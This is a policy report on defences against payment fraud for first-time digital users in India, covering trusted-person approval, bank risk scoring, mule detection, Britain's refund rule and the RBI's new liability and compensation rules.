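A scammer usually has to convince only one person, and trusted-person approval adds a second. Suppose Meena nominates her son. When she tries to send a large sum, he sees the amount and the recipient's details and has an hour to approve or reject the payment. If he does nothing, the payment lapses. He can't see her balance or move her money. The caller has spent half an hour winning Meena's confidence, but her son hasn't heard the call, so he may ask why a gas refund requires her to pay someone called Suresh Yadav.

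Unlike a verification routine, this check doesn't depend on Meena remembering to consult anyone. The bank will send the request to her son even if a scammer has told her not to mention the refund to her family.

The November draft's exemption for UPI removes most of this benefit for first-time users, because UPI is the system they are most likely to use. The April version would have required approval for UPI transfers of more than ₹50,000 between individuals. The November draft lets customers choose a lower threshold, which would suit people with smaller savings, but the check won't apply to UPI payments, so a scammer could avoid it by asking to be paid that way.

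If Meena and her son share a phone, the approval request may arrive on the handset she is holding while the scammer gives her instructions. Her son might also start approving payments without checking them after the first few, much as people stop reading warnings, or he might be at work when she needs to pay a hospital deposit to an individual's account.

Some customers have good reason not to want a relative involved. The person most willing to supervise a woman's payments may want to control her money, and he would learn whom she pays, though not her balance. The draft requires both people to consent and imposes a 24-hour wait before the arrangement starts or changes. But a bank can't easily tell whether a customer has consented freely when one family member operates the phone for everyone. The RBI also noted in April that a trusted person would decide whether payments went through despite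 having no legal interest in the account.

Ireland and Singapore give the trusted person less power. According to the RBI's paper, Irish customers can name someone for the bank to contact if it suspects fraud or can't reach the customer, but this person can't make decisions. Singapore's national pension fund began letting members name up to two people to receive copies of important transaction notifications in February 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force. These arrangements interfere less with the customer's freedom, but they stop a payment only if the bank or the contact acts in time.

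Voluntary approval also has a drawback, since people have to arrange it before they need it. Singapore's experience with other optional protections suggests that take-up could vary widely. More than 1.1 million phone subscribers there have blocked overseas calls, but only about 270,000 have blocked overseas text messages, even though all phone companies offer both options.

Compulsory approval for people over 70, as in the April version, would not have solved this. In Singapore, people aged 65 and over made up 14.8% of scam victims in 2025 and lost an average of S$37,053 each, the most of any age group. Their losses work out at about 22% of the total, so an age rule would have missed more than three quarters of the money lost. India's figures may differ, but younger people can also be inexperienced with digital payments.

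### Scams that last for days

"Digital arrest" is the hardest case for all these defences. A fake police officer or judge orders the victim to stay on a video call and forbids them to speak to anyone. Some victims remain under this supervision for days while they transfer their savings, often believing the authorities will return the money after checking it. In India, digital arrests reportedly led to over 21,900 complaints and losses of more than ₹647 crore between January and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026).

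The average loss to a digital arrest was nearly ₹3 lakh. Assuming fraud overall continued at the pace of the first half of the year, digital arrests made up about 1% of complaints but 5% of the money lost. Most first-time users don't have that much to lose, but some do, such as a retired person who has just started using a smartphone.

A one-hour delay is meant to interrupt the scammer's influence, but here the scammer can wait with the victim. If the bank rings to ask about the payment, the victim may give the answer the scammer told them to give. Someone who believes they are under arrest will whitelist an account, raise a spending limit or not use the Stop Switch if an "officer" tells them to. A scam that lasts three days can even outlast the 24-hour wait to change a trusted person.

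A trusted person who is already appointed has a better chance of stopping the scam, because the approval request reaches someone outside it. For this to work in longer scams, the bank could notify the trusted person as soon as the customer asks to remove them, which would give that person 24 hours' warning. The scammer could still use UPI, which the draft exempts, though sending a large sum that way may take several days if the bank's daily limits are low.

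A delay can also be useful if the bank requires a further check before releasing the money. Someone who has never sent more than ₹5,000 and suddenly sends ₹2 lakh to a stranger is behaving unusually, even if they calmly confirm the payment. The bank could hold the money until the customer visits a branch or speaks to a relative. Temporarily taking the decision away from the customer is a serious step, and a bank that did it often would hold up many genuine purchases and payments for family emergencies.

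Singapore has gone further than India. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who still believe a scammer after officers have spoken to them. They had issued only 12 orders by 1 February 2026, although Singapore recorded 3,363 cases of scammers impersonating officials in 2025 alone. Officers may have persuaded most of the victims they reached without needing an order. The police say they and their partners helped victims avoid at least S$348 million in losses in 2025 by contacting them at various stages of a scam, though it is hard to know how much those victims would otherwise have sent.

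Business Standard reports that in a recent digital-arrest case, India's Supreme Court wanted banks to identify payments that don't fit a customer's past behaviour and temporarily suspend the suspicious ones. Such a hold could also apply to a ₹3,000 UPI payment if the bank had good enough information to tell it apart from the millions of ordinary ones.

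## Screening by banks and phone networks, and liability for losses

Banks score payments and accounts for risk to decide which payments to hold, while phone networks try to stop scammers from reaching users. Both defences could protect Meena even if she can't read and has never heard of refund scams. How hard companies work on these defences depends partly on who has to cover the losses when a scam succeeds.

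### How a bank scores a payment

When Meena approves the "refund", her bank's software can compare the payment with her past behaviour in a fraction of a second. It can check whether the amount is unusual, whether she has paid this person before and whether she is using her own phone. It combines these checks with anything the bank knows about the receiving account, such as its age or earlier fraud reports, to produce a risk score. The bank chooses the scores at which it will show a warning, hold the payment or refuse it.

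Newcomers are harder to score than other customers because they have so little history. Nearly everyone Meena pays is a new payee.

Fraud is also very rare. If all 24 lakh fraud complaints in 2025 had concerned UPI, about one UPI payment in 125,000 would have led to a complaint. The table assumes 825 million payments a day and software that catches 80% of reported frauds, or about 5,260 a day.

| Genuine payments flagged by mistake | Number a day | Genuine payments flagged per fraud caught |
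|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 825,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82,500 | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,250 | 1.6 |

A bank could show warnings at the error rate in the first row, but it could not realistically make 157 people visit a branch for every fraud it stopped. To hold payments on this scale, it would need an error rate close to the one in the last row.

Better information about the receiving account would help most. That account is often at another bank, so Meena's bank may know almost nothing about it. The Reserve Bank of India's April 2026 paper describes a prototype, the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, that would send the payer's bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment goes through. India has also set up a non-profit company, the Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, to detect and analyse payment fraud, according to Construction World's *RBI Strengthens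 Framework on Unauthorised Electronic Banking Transactions*.

### Finding mule accounts

A mule account is easier to recognise than a single fraudulent payment because it leaves a longer record. Detection software is usually trained on accounts that investigators have confirmed as mules. It then looks for others that behave the same way, for example an account that sat unused for a year, then received money from 30 strangers and passed it all on within minutes. Bank staff can review the most suspicious accounts and restrict them.

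In 2024, the RBI's innovation subsidiary built MuleHunter.AI, a tool for detecting mule accounts. The April paper says it allows "quick and effective detection" but gives no figures for how many mules it finds or how many innocent customers it flags. Both matter to first-time users. Like a mule, a vegetable seller with a new account receives money from strangers and may send it straight to a wholesaler. If the bank freezes her account by mistake, she can't buy the next day's stock.

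Banks also need to act quickly once they find a mule. On 27 November 2026 the RBI issued rules that give payments banks, which offer basic accounts but don't lend, a standard procedure with deadlines for restricting highly suspicious accounts. The rules apply from July 2027, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

### The proposed ₹25 lakh cap

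The April paper also proposed limiting how much money an account can receive in a year unless the bank has reviewed the account. Every account belonging to an individual, sole proprietor or partnership would start out flagged, and the bank would set a yearly limit of ₹25 lakh or less for flagged accounts. The bank could remove the flag after seeing evidence that the customer needed to receive more, such as proof of income or business turnover.

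If a payment took a flagged account over its limit, the money would appear in the account but the owner couldn't spend it. The owner would have about 30 days to show that the payment was genuine. Otherwise the bank would return it to the sender, so a victim could get the money back without anyone having to trace it.

The cap would probably catch few of the accounts that receive money directly from victims. Reported losses since 2021 average roughly ₹2 lakh for each of the 32 lakh accounts on the government's list, or 8% of the cap. Some accounts surely received far more, and the cap could work better on accounts further along the chain, where thieves gather money from many mules. But an account used only for small scams, at about ₹2,200 a victim, could take money from more than 1,100 people before reaching ₹25 lakh.

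A lower limit would catch more mules but also more small traders. Even at ₹25 lakh, a shopkeeper who takes in an average of ₹6,850 a day would reach the limit, though most of that money is spent on stock.

### Screening calls and messages

A phone network can detect suspicious numbers from their calling patterns, without listening to calls. For example, if a number calls thousands of strangers and rarely gets a call back, the network can block it or label its calls as suspected spam. Software on the phone can also examine the text of a message or, with the user's permission, what is said during a call. But many first-time users have basic or old phones that may not be able to run this software.

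India has also reserved numbers for genuine businesses. According to the Reserve Bank of India, the telecoms regulator has told companies to use numbers starting with 1600 for calls about transactions and services, and numbers starting with 1400 for marketing. If someone calls Meena from an ordinary mobile number and claims to be her bank, she can hang up, however convincing they sound.

The test works only if networks stop scammers from displaying false numbers and if Meena remembers to use it. In the Nigerian trial, a quarter of people replied to a text that lacked the code they had been told to expect. A phone that automatically showed "not a bank number" would be more reliable, but it would have to detect that the caller was claiming to be a bank.

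Reserved numbers also don't stop scams on messaging apps, which Indian victims in Falvey and Hackwood's survey named more often than voice calls. In Britain, even perfect screening of calls and texts would have missed most fraud cases. Frontier Economics, citing the country's payments regulator, reports that calls and texts were the starting point for 12% of cases and 31% of the money lost, while online platforms accounted for 69% of cases and 30% of the money.

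The number of calls a network blocks is a poor measure of how much fraud it prevents. In 2025, Singapore's phone companies blocked about 7,000 potential scam calls for every scam reported there. Most of those calls would not have defrauded anyone, and some of the callers probably tried again from another number. A randomised trial of a new call filter would measure its benefit properly.

### Why liability matters

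Suppose a bank could spend ₹60 lakh on software that would prevent ₹1 crore of fraud. The public would be better off by ₹40 lakh. But if victims bear all the losses, the bank gains only some goodwill and lower complaint-handling costs. If the bank must refund victims in full, the software saves it ₹1 crore and is worth buying.

Splitting the refund between the sending and receiving banks weakens this incentive, because the bank that buys the software saves only ₹50 lakh. But the split also gives the receiving bank a reason to act. That bank opened the mule account and can see the money arrive and leave, yet the victim is not its customer, so it loses little goodwill when she is robbed.

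### The British refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most victims of APP fraud within the country, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Previously, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms refunded 17%.

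A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was not cautious enough, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim. It can do neither if a vulnerability made the scam harder for the customer to resist. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and generally excludes transfers between a person's own accounts.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made the rule and commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate its first year. Frontier required data from 23 payment firms covering about 95% of the market, surveyed firms and held 25 interviews. It compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, leaving out the months between because some firms had started preparing early.

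Frontier counted each scam on the date it happened rather than the date the victim made a claim. It included only losses that victims reported within six months, because recent scams have had less time to be reported. It also adjusted for a yearly summer peak.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of APP fraud | | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| APP fraud per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
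| Scam payments a month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

As a share of the money people were sending, fraud fell even more, by about 36%. But the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams. Frontier found some evidence that fraudsters were asking victims for several smaller payments instead of one large one.

The banking trade body's figures show APP claims rising in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation, but many of these claims concern older frauds. The trade body counts claims when firms close them, and investment scams can take an average of 18 months to come to light. Frontier's data roughly matches the trade body's when both exclude investment scams and count by claim date. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about investment scams.

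### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms that the rule gave the most reason to act. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some did not cut theirs at all. Fraud sent by firms' own customers followed a similar pattern.

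Chance could explain part of this pattern, since a firm with unusually high fraud in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. But some of these firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to payments, as the best performers, and cuts of more than half at all five are hard to attribute to chance alone.

Statements from firms also support the refund rule. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code said its new liability led to a review by the chief executive, new detection software and holds on risky payments. It reported losses about 50% below its forecast, though this is the firm's own figure and the forecast may have been too high. A firm that had signed the code said it would not have made major changes to mule detection at that time without the rule.

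Other safeguards changed in the same period. The Frontier Economics technical report explains that payee-name checks had covered about 90% of transactions since 2020, before the comparison began, but expansions in October 2023 and October 2024 raised coverage to about 99% of instant payments. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, banks gained the power to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours. A bank that holds a payment must tell the customer why, and can contact the recipient's bank or the police while the money is still in the customer's account.

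Frontier treated both measures as background and did not estimate their effects. The name checks can explain only a little of the fall, since most customers already had them. The effect of banks' power to hold payments is harder to separate from that of the refund rule because the two probably work together. A bank that has to refund the victim has a much stronger reason to hold the payment.

Frontier concludes that the refund rule drove the fall "at least partially" but can't say how much of the fall it caused. The PSR attributes the whole £73 million to its policy in its statement on the evaluation. Frontier's conclusion fits the evidence better. The effect could also be larger than £73 million if fraud would otherwise have grown.

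### Who got refunds

Victims' chances of a refund still depended heavily on their bank. Firms that had signed the old code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. Part of the gap comes from differences in record-keeping and in how many customers fell for scams outside the rule. Among claims that firms accepted as eligible, they refunded 88% in the first year. The PSR now puts the figure for claims within the rule at 97%.

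Firms also used their discretion very differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason. The share of claimants whom firms classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. Being classed as vulnerable would matter a great deal to a first-time user, because a bank that recognised her inexperience as a vulnerability couldn't blame her for ignoring a warning.

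The £100 deduction takes a larger share of small claims than of large ones. Someone who loses £120 could get back only £20, while someone who loses £10,000 could get back £9,900. A PSR survey of more than 1,500 British adults found that the most common APP frauds were purchase scams of under £200.

### Displacement and costs

Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. That increase began before the rule, and Frontier's main estimate already includes much of it.

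The rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Their total refund bill didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Frontier also considered two less certain amounts: a possible further £18 million fall in scams that are slow to surface, and a £39 million rise in international scams. Counting the first as a benefit and all of the second as a cost gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, so the financial case is closer than the 21% headline figure suggests. Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, partly because these sums exclude the value of the distress that victims avoided.

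Frontier also heard concerns that firms might stop serving riskier customers, though it found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market so far. In India, where banks earn little or nothing from UPI payments, a bank facing large refunds might be tempted to turn away inexperienced customers.

### Do refunds make people careless?

The main objection to refunds is that people will take less care if somebody else bears the loss. Some might also invent scams to claim money. British firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and 0.5% because the claim was fraudulent. According to the PSR, the evaluation shows no sign of the reckless behaviour that some critics predicted.

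These rejection rates are weak evidence. Firms told Frontier that carelessness was hard to prove even when they suspected it, and a few believed false claims had increased. More importantly, only 24% of British consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. A refund can't make people careless if they don't know about it, so the first year could not properly test the objection.

In the PSR survey, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant than before, though being scammed may have made them warier even without the refund. A refund doesn't undo the experience, and Frontier cites a survey in which 85% of APP fraud victims reported lasting effects. Few people would choose to go through that for the chance of getting their own money back.

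Losses fell in the first year, so any extra carelessness was too small to prevent that. A bank could test for carelessness more fairly by telling a random half of its customers about the refund and recording how both halves respond to warnings.

### India's rules from January 2027

India's older rules focused on payments that the customer had not authorised. New directions dated 24 June 2026 cover a wider range of fraud, according to the law firm ELP's *Alerts & Updates 26th Jun 2026* (2026). They apply to payments from 1 January 2027. The RBI (2026) issued parallel versions for seven kinds of bank, including the small and rural banks that its November draft on customer controls leaves out.

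The table summarises who bears the loss under the RBI's *Local Area Banks – Responsible Business Conduct* directions (2026). The RBI's *Rural Co-operative Banks* version (2026) has the same terms.

| Cause of the loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| The bank's negligence | The bank, whether or not the customer reports it |
| A failure elsewhere, such as at a payment app or phone company | Not the customer, if they report it within five days; after that, the bank's policy decides |
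| The customer's negligence | The customer, minus any compensation for small losses |
| Unauthorised payments made after the customer reports the fraud | The bank |

The bank must prove that the customer is liable, which helps people who don't know how to argue a case. It has 45 days to decide a complaint about a domestic payment. It must also accept fraud reports around the clock. After every electronic payment of more than ₹500, it must send the customer a text with a number they can text to object to the payment.

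But the definition of customer negligence fits first-time users badly. It includes giving a PIN or password to another person to make payments, "whether intentionally or otherwise". A woman who lets her nephew enter her PIN because she can't read the screen is therefore negligent. A customer who ignores a specific and clear warning from the bank is also negligent, and the directions make no exception for customers who can't read the warning.

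Meena may have a more basic problem, because the directions, read literally, do not seem to cover her. They cover payments that someone else makes with stolen credentials, and payments that the customer approves "under coercion or duress". The victim of a digital arrest fits the second description, but nobody threatened Meena. She approved the payment herself because she believed a friendly lie. But the directions also treat ignoring a scam warning as negligence, which suggests that the RBI had deceived customers in mind too. Until the RBI clarifies this, banks could decide identical cases differently.

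### What a poor user could recover

If her claim qualifies, Meena could get back most of a small loss. For total losses of up to ₹50,000 caused by the customer's negligence, the directions provide 85% of the unrecovered amount, up to ₹25,000. She must report the fraud within five days to both her bank and either the national portal or the 1930 helpline. The table assumes the authorities recover nothing.

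| Amount lost | Compensation | Left for the victim to bear |
|---|---|---|
| ₹3,000 | ₹2,550 | ₹450 |
| ₹12,000 | ₹10,200 | ₹1,800 |
| ₹40,000 | ₹25,000 | ₹15,000 |
| ₹50,000 | ₹25,000 | ₹25,000 |
| ₹51,000 | Nothing | ₹51,000 |

Victims now recover almost nothing, so this is a huge improvement for the poorest of them. Nearly 65% of digital banking fraud cases would fall within the ₹50,000 limit, according to RBI data in Business Today (2026). But the cut-off is very harsh on someone who loses slightly more.

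Each person can claim only once in their lifetime. If Meena claims ₹850 for a ₹1,000 loss in February, she gets nothing for a ₹20,000 loss in June. The scheme also covers only frauds in its first year, so unless the RBI extends it, it will end before many future users come online.

Claiming compensation also takes some skill. Meena has to notice the loss, know about the helpline, report it twice within five days and later fill in a form with her complaint number. If the bank takes the full 45 days to decide and another five to pay, she could wait seven weeks for money she needed for food. Only half of British victims seek a refund. If half of eligible Indian victims claimed, compensation would cover about 43% of small losses on average. Banks could help by filing the portal report for the customer during her first phone call.

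If the bank's poor service caused the loss, she can also complain to the RBI's ombudsman, which can award up to ₹30 lakh for the loss and ₹3 lakh for distress and expenses (Sen, 2026, *RBI Ombudsman Scheme allows compensation of up to Rs 33 lakh*). This could help people whose losses are too large for the compensation scheme, but they would need to show that the bank was at fault.

The scheme gives banks little reason to prevent fraud. On a small domestic loss, the RBI pays 65%, while the victim's bank and the receiving bank pay 10% each. Preventing a ₹3,000 fraud saves each bank ₹300, compared with ₹1,500 under an equal split of a full refund. Even if every reported loss of up to ₹50,000 qualified, the banks' combined share would be at most about ₹370 crore a year, or 1.6% of the losses reported in 2025.

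If a bank is found negligent, it must return all the money, and the ₹50,000 limit doesn't apply. The June definition of negligence covers failures such as not sending alerts, not acting on a customer's report or lacking security systems that the RBI requires. It doesn't specifically mention opening an account for a mule or letting through a payment that was very unusual for the customer.

MK reports that the RBI's November 2026 draft would widen the definition from 1 January 2027, six months before the rest of the draft takes effect. Business Standard argues in an editorial that giving customers more controls must not let banks escape responsibility for preventing fraud and compensating victims. If the final definition covered failures to act on clear signs of a mule account or a scam payment, a bank that ignored those signs would owe Meena her full ₹12,000, whereas the compensation scheme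 would cost it only ₹1,200.

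## Whether the trial results apply to first-time users

Bank screening can protect Meena even if she does nothing. Tips, training and warnings protect her only if she responds as people in the trials did, and most of those people had more schooling than she has, or more practice with phones and payments.

### Who took part in the trials

| Trial | Where participants came from | Who they were | What taking part required |
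|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tips, Kenya | Online survey panel | 73% educated beyond secondary school; 96% recent users of digital finance | Internet access and reading |
| Fraud lessons, Nigeria | Online farm-trade platform | Nearly nine in ten owned a business | Listening, reading and writing |
| ShieldUp! game, India | No details published | No breakdown published | An on-screen game and reading |
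| UPI warnings, India | Mostly university mailing lists | 38 of 46 were graduates | Zoom, and English or Hindi |
| Audio game, Uganda | Free menu on a phone network | Mobile money users | Any basic phone |
| Course on false health news, Bihar | Villages | Teenagers | Attending classes |

None of the scam trials was designed to study people who had just come online. The Kenyan panel represents them particularly poorly. Kubilay and colleagues report that 99% of participants had internet access and that they used five digital financial services on average. More than half had already fallen for a scam.

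In the UPI study, *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, 20 of the 46 participants had used UPI for two years or less. They were fairly new to digital payments, but probably few of them were new to the internet. The paper describes its findings as most relevant to young, educated Indians.

It is hard to say how similar the ShieldUp! players were to first-time internet users, because Roy and colleagues didn't publish the players' age, gender, income or education. They must have collected this information, since they adjusted their results for it.

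The Ugandan trial is the most relevant to first-time users, because its game worked on any phone and for people who couldn't read. But its players had chosen to start the game and already used mobile money, so they probably knew what a genuine payment message looked like. The result is a reasonable guide for someone who has used mobile money for years and is buying a first smartphone, but a weaker one for Meena, who is new to both.

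People who have not yet joined UPI differ even more from most trial participants. Kwatra, Narang and colleagues surveyed 4,805 people in four districts of Bihar and Maharashtra for *Understanding UPI through User Experience* (2025). The sample isn't representative of either state, but the differences between users and non-users are very large.

| | Personal UPI users (3,283) | Non-users (780) |
|---|---|---|
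| No formal schooling | 1% | 27% |
| College education | 34% | 4% |
| Women | 36% | 52% |
| Over 45 | 5% | 37% |
| Keypad phone, own or shared | 0% | 60% |
| Shared phone of any kind | 1% | 23% |

Some of these non-users will never use UPI, and the younger and better educated will probably start first. Even so, a defence that has worked only for graduates with smartphones is largely untested on the people in the right-hand column.

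### Results for women and less experienced users

The Kenyan trial provides some evidence about how much experience matters. Before anyone saw the tips, people who used a wider range of digital financial services scored 3 percentage points higher at telling scams from genuine messages, a difference of about one message in 30. Women scored 3 points lower than men, even after Kubilay and colleagues allowed for age, education and income.

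The tips may have widened the gap between more and less experienced users. They seemed to improve overall accuracy among people with post-secondary education and among those who used five or more services, but not among the rest. If that is right, a bank that texts the same tips to everyone mostly helps customers who were already better at spotting scams.

But these subgroups are small. About 270 participants had no post-secondary education, or fewer than 70 in each of the trial's four groups. The margin of error on the effect of tips was about 4 points either way in the full sample, and would be about 8 points for a group roughly a quarter of the size. The tips could have helped less educated people by 5 points without the trial detecting it.

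Kubilay and colleagues also split the sample by at least seven characteristics, including age, income and whether people lived in a town. With 14 or more subgroups, one could easily show an effect by chance. The findings on education and experience are plausible, because people need to understand a tip to use it, but they are tentative and worth testing in another trial.

In Uganda, the share of people who lost money fell about 2.4 percentage points more among women than among men, assuming half the respondents were women. GASA reports no statistical test of this difference. It could be due to chance if there were 4,700 responses, roughly the minimum that fits the published results, but probably not if there were 6,500 or more.

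Untrained women also had a higher rate of loss than untrained men, so they had more room to improve. The training may have brought women up to the level men already had. If so, the result would be encouraging for newcomers who start with little knowledge.

Bird and Mazer also found that in Uganda the training reduced losses among people who had recently been scammed, while those who hadn't mainly saved and reported more. This result is less encouraging for newcomers, many of whom have never knowingly met a scammer and so might get less protection from the game. However, if the researchers asked about recent scams only after the training, the training could have changed who was in each group, which would make the comparison unreliable. In Kenya, past victims did no better or worse on the test than anyone else.

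Surveys may also measure losses less accurately among people with little schooling. Kubilay and colleagues cite a Kenyan phone survey in which 68% of users with tertiary education reported a recent scam attempt, compared with 50% of those with secondary education or less. Scammers may target educated people more, or less educated people may not recognise some attempts. In the second case, training people to recognise fraud could increase the losses they report, and a trial would understate the benefit.

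### Judging messages without experience

Meena can notice that a message is odd only if she knows what her bank's messages normally look like. As a newcomer, she has seen very few, so advice based on surface cues is likely to help her less than it helped the Kenyan panel. The same applies to a warning such as "Does this payment look right?"

Some official advice would be nearly impossible for Meena to follow. *Security and Privacy Advice for UPI Users in India* (Mungara, Sri Ramulu and Acar, 2025) reviewed guidance from 16 regulators, banks and payment apps and interviewed 26 UPI users. Common advice included avoiding unknown calls and texts. Almost every official who contacts Meena is unknown to her, so she would have to ignore her real bank too. The same sources tell people to enter a UPI PIN only when sending money. Applying that rule takes no experience, and neither does following a verification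 routine.

Payee-name checks also work less well for inexperienced users, partly because some small shops take payments through personal accounts. In the survey by Kwatra and colleagues, 25% of merchants used a personal UPI account for their business, and in rural Patna 44% did. Someone who pays a vegetable seller under the name "Ramesh Kumar" every day may not find it suspicious when a payment to a gas company shows the name "Suresh Yadav".

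### Shared phones and help with payments

Among non-users who had heard of UPI, 31% of women shared a phone, compared with 10% of men. Training on a shared phone may reach the wrong person. Meena's son might play a scam-awareness game on the family phone in the evening, and she might answer the scammer's call the next morning. An audio game has an advantage because a family can listen to it together.

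Sharing can also distort a trial's results. If one person plays the game and another answers the survey months later, the training will look less effective than it was for the player. If the player teaches the rest of the family, a study that follows only the player will miss some of the benefit.

The RBI safety sheet that Roy and colleagues gave their comparison group said never to share a PIN, even with family. People who need help because they can't use the keypad or read the screen can't make a payment without breaking this rule. It would be safer for a helper to approve the payment with their own PIN, but the RBI's November draft leaves UPI out of trusted-person approval.

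Shopkeepers often act as informal cash machines. Merchants told Kwatra and colleagues that customers send money to a shop's UPI account and collect the same amount in cash. This helps where there are few ATMs, but it makes honest shops' accounts look even more like mule accounts. Strict screening could freeze the account of the only person in a village who helps newcomers get cash.

A shopkeeper is also an obvious person for Meena to ask about a suspicious call, but he may not know much more about UPI than she does. In the same survey, 64% of merchants had needed help to set up UPI, and 9% reported losing money, compared with 4% of personal users. Merchants handle more payments, so their higher rate of loss doesn't show that they are easier to fool. The survey still suggests that banks should train shopkeepers as well as customers, since one well-informed shopkeeper could help many people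 nearby.

### Reading, language and basic phones

Warnings on an app's screen don't help people who pay by keypad phone. They can make UPI payments through a voice service, UPI 123Pay, which could in principle read out the recipient's name and say that money is about to leave the account. But at least 27% of the personal users in Kwatra and colleagues' sample didn't know about features like this, and nearly all of them had smartphones.

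Language barriers are easier to fix than illiteracy. An English warning is useless to someone in Ratnagiri who reads only Marathi, but the app's maker can translate it, and many UPI apps already come in local languages. Translation won't help the 27% of non-users with no formal schooling. Someone who can't read may also learn to tap past every pop-up to complete a payment, so an unreadable warning could make them less likely to notice a spoken or pictorial one later.

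Spoken training looks much more promising for this group. Kubilay and colleagues suggest that written tips may have worked better for educated people partly because they were written, and cite earlier research that found something similar. The Ugandan game avoided this problem. It would still need testing in India, with Indian scams and in people's home languages, because a story about mobile money doesn't teach people that a UPI PIN is for sending money, not receiving it.

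People also need some basic knowledge before safety advice makes sense. Among non-users with no more than five years of schooling, 66% had never heard of UPI, so a lesson for them would have to explain what it does before explaining how criminals abuse it. One woman in Nalanda told the researchers that she had learned several times how to use UPI and then forgotten, which suggests that a single lesson when someone opens an account won't be enough.

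### Finding someone to call

A verification routine requires a trusted number to call, and many people don't have one. In Kwatra and colleagues' survey, about two in five personal users and a similar share of merchants didn't know where to get help when something went wrong, though these figures come from a small subgroup. According to *To Pay or Not to Pay?*, the support pages in PhonePe, Google Pay and Paytm mostly deal with failed payments and generally offer no contact for people who have lost money to fraud.

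Mungara and colleagues recommend official websites and banking apps as sources of information, but they found that much of the advice on those websites never reaches users. Meena may not be able to tell an official website from a fake one. Her bank could solve much of this problem by saving its number in her phone when she opens the account, or by printing it in her passbook. She could then do the "check" step without searching for the number.

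A first-time user who has no number to call can still check a claim by walking to a branch or asking a neighbour, but only if she has time. A payment delay therefore helps her more than it helps someone who can check a claim in two minutes. Automatic protections, such as low starting limits and bank screening, also matter more for her because they work even if she has nobody to ask.

### People who stop using digital payments

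Scams can also harm people who never lose money to them, if fear keeps those people from using services that would help them. Kubilay and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 90% of Kenyan adults worried about fraud when using digital services, and 71% of the self-employed said they limited their use because of it. Limiting use could mean anything from refusing large payments to stopping altogether, so the 71% figure doesn't show how many people stopped using the services.

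Other surveys suggest that fear is common but seldom the main obstacle. Half of the non-users in India who had heard of UPI named scams or security as a concern. But when Kwatra and colleagues asked them why they didn't use it, only about 15% mentioned a lack of trust, while more than 40% said they didn't know how. Among current users, 8% preferred cash or other methods, and about a third of these (roughly 3% of all users) had little trust in online payments. In Uganda, a survey by Innovations for Poverty Action (2022) found that few customers had changed how they used digital finance because of problems they had experienced.

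These surveys could miss some people who were frightened away. Kwatra and colleagues counted anyone who hadn't used UPI for three months as a non-user, so that group mixes people who stopped using it with people who never started.

Giving up UPI can be expensive. One merchant in Ratnagiri said that a trip to the bank used to take two or three hours. If giving up UPI means one extra trip a month, and an hour of a person's time is worth ₹50, the trips would cost about ₹1,500 a year. A campaign that saved one person from a ₹3,000 scam but frightened two people away from UPI would then cost as much as it saved within a year.

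A bad defence can also look effective if people stop using digital payments, because reported losses would fall without anyone getting better at spotting scams. The Kenyan survey found that advanced users had lost more than twice as much to fraud as basic users, probably because they had more money at risk. A trial should therefore measure how much people use digital payments as well as how much they lose.

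In the Ugandan trial, trained users made more use of mobile money, so their lower losses are unlikely to come from people giving up the service. In Kenya, the tips had no clear effect on trust in digital finance, although they made people reject more genuine messages.

A Kenyan trial registered in July 2026, *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026), will test the effect of fear more directly. It randomly assigns about 3,500 members of an online panel to five groups of about 700. Two groups receive information meant to make scams seem either more or less common. Two others receive feedback meant to raise or lower their confidence in spotting scams, and the fifth receives neither.

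The researchers then ask participants which digital services they expect to use and have them choose between payment methods. Some participants later receive a text offering a genuine online opportunity, which shows whether fear makes them turn down something useful. The researchers also measure responses to a fraudulent message and, in a follow-up survey, ask which services people actually used. If hearing that scams are common makes people avoid the genuine offer as well as the fraudulent one, awareness campaigns that stress the scale of fraud may be doing harm.

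The trial is due to run until the end of February 2027, and its registry entry has no results. Its participants will again be people comfortable enough online to join a survey panel, so it can't show what frightens someone like Meena in her first month. India may soon have a good way to find people like her. If new accounts start with digital payments switched off, as the RBI's November draft proposes, banks will know the day each customer turns them on. They could offer a spoken lesson to a random half of these customers, then compare the two groups' losses and use of digital payments over the following year.

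## What voice cloning changes

Many people who can't read a payment warning can recognise their son's voice on the phone. First-time users who rely on speech more than text may depend mainly on a familiar voice to know who is asking for money. A voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, can fake that voice.

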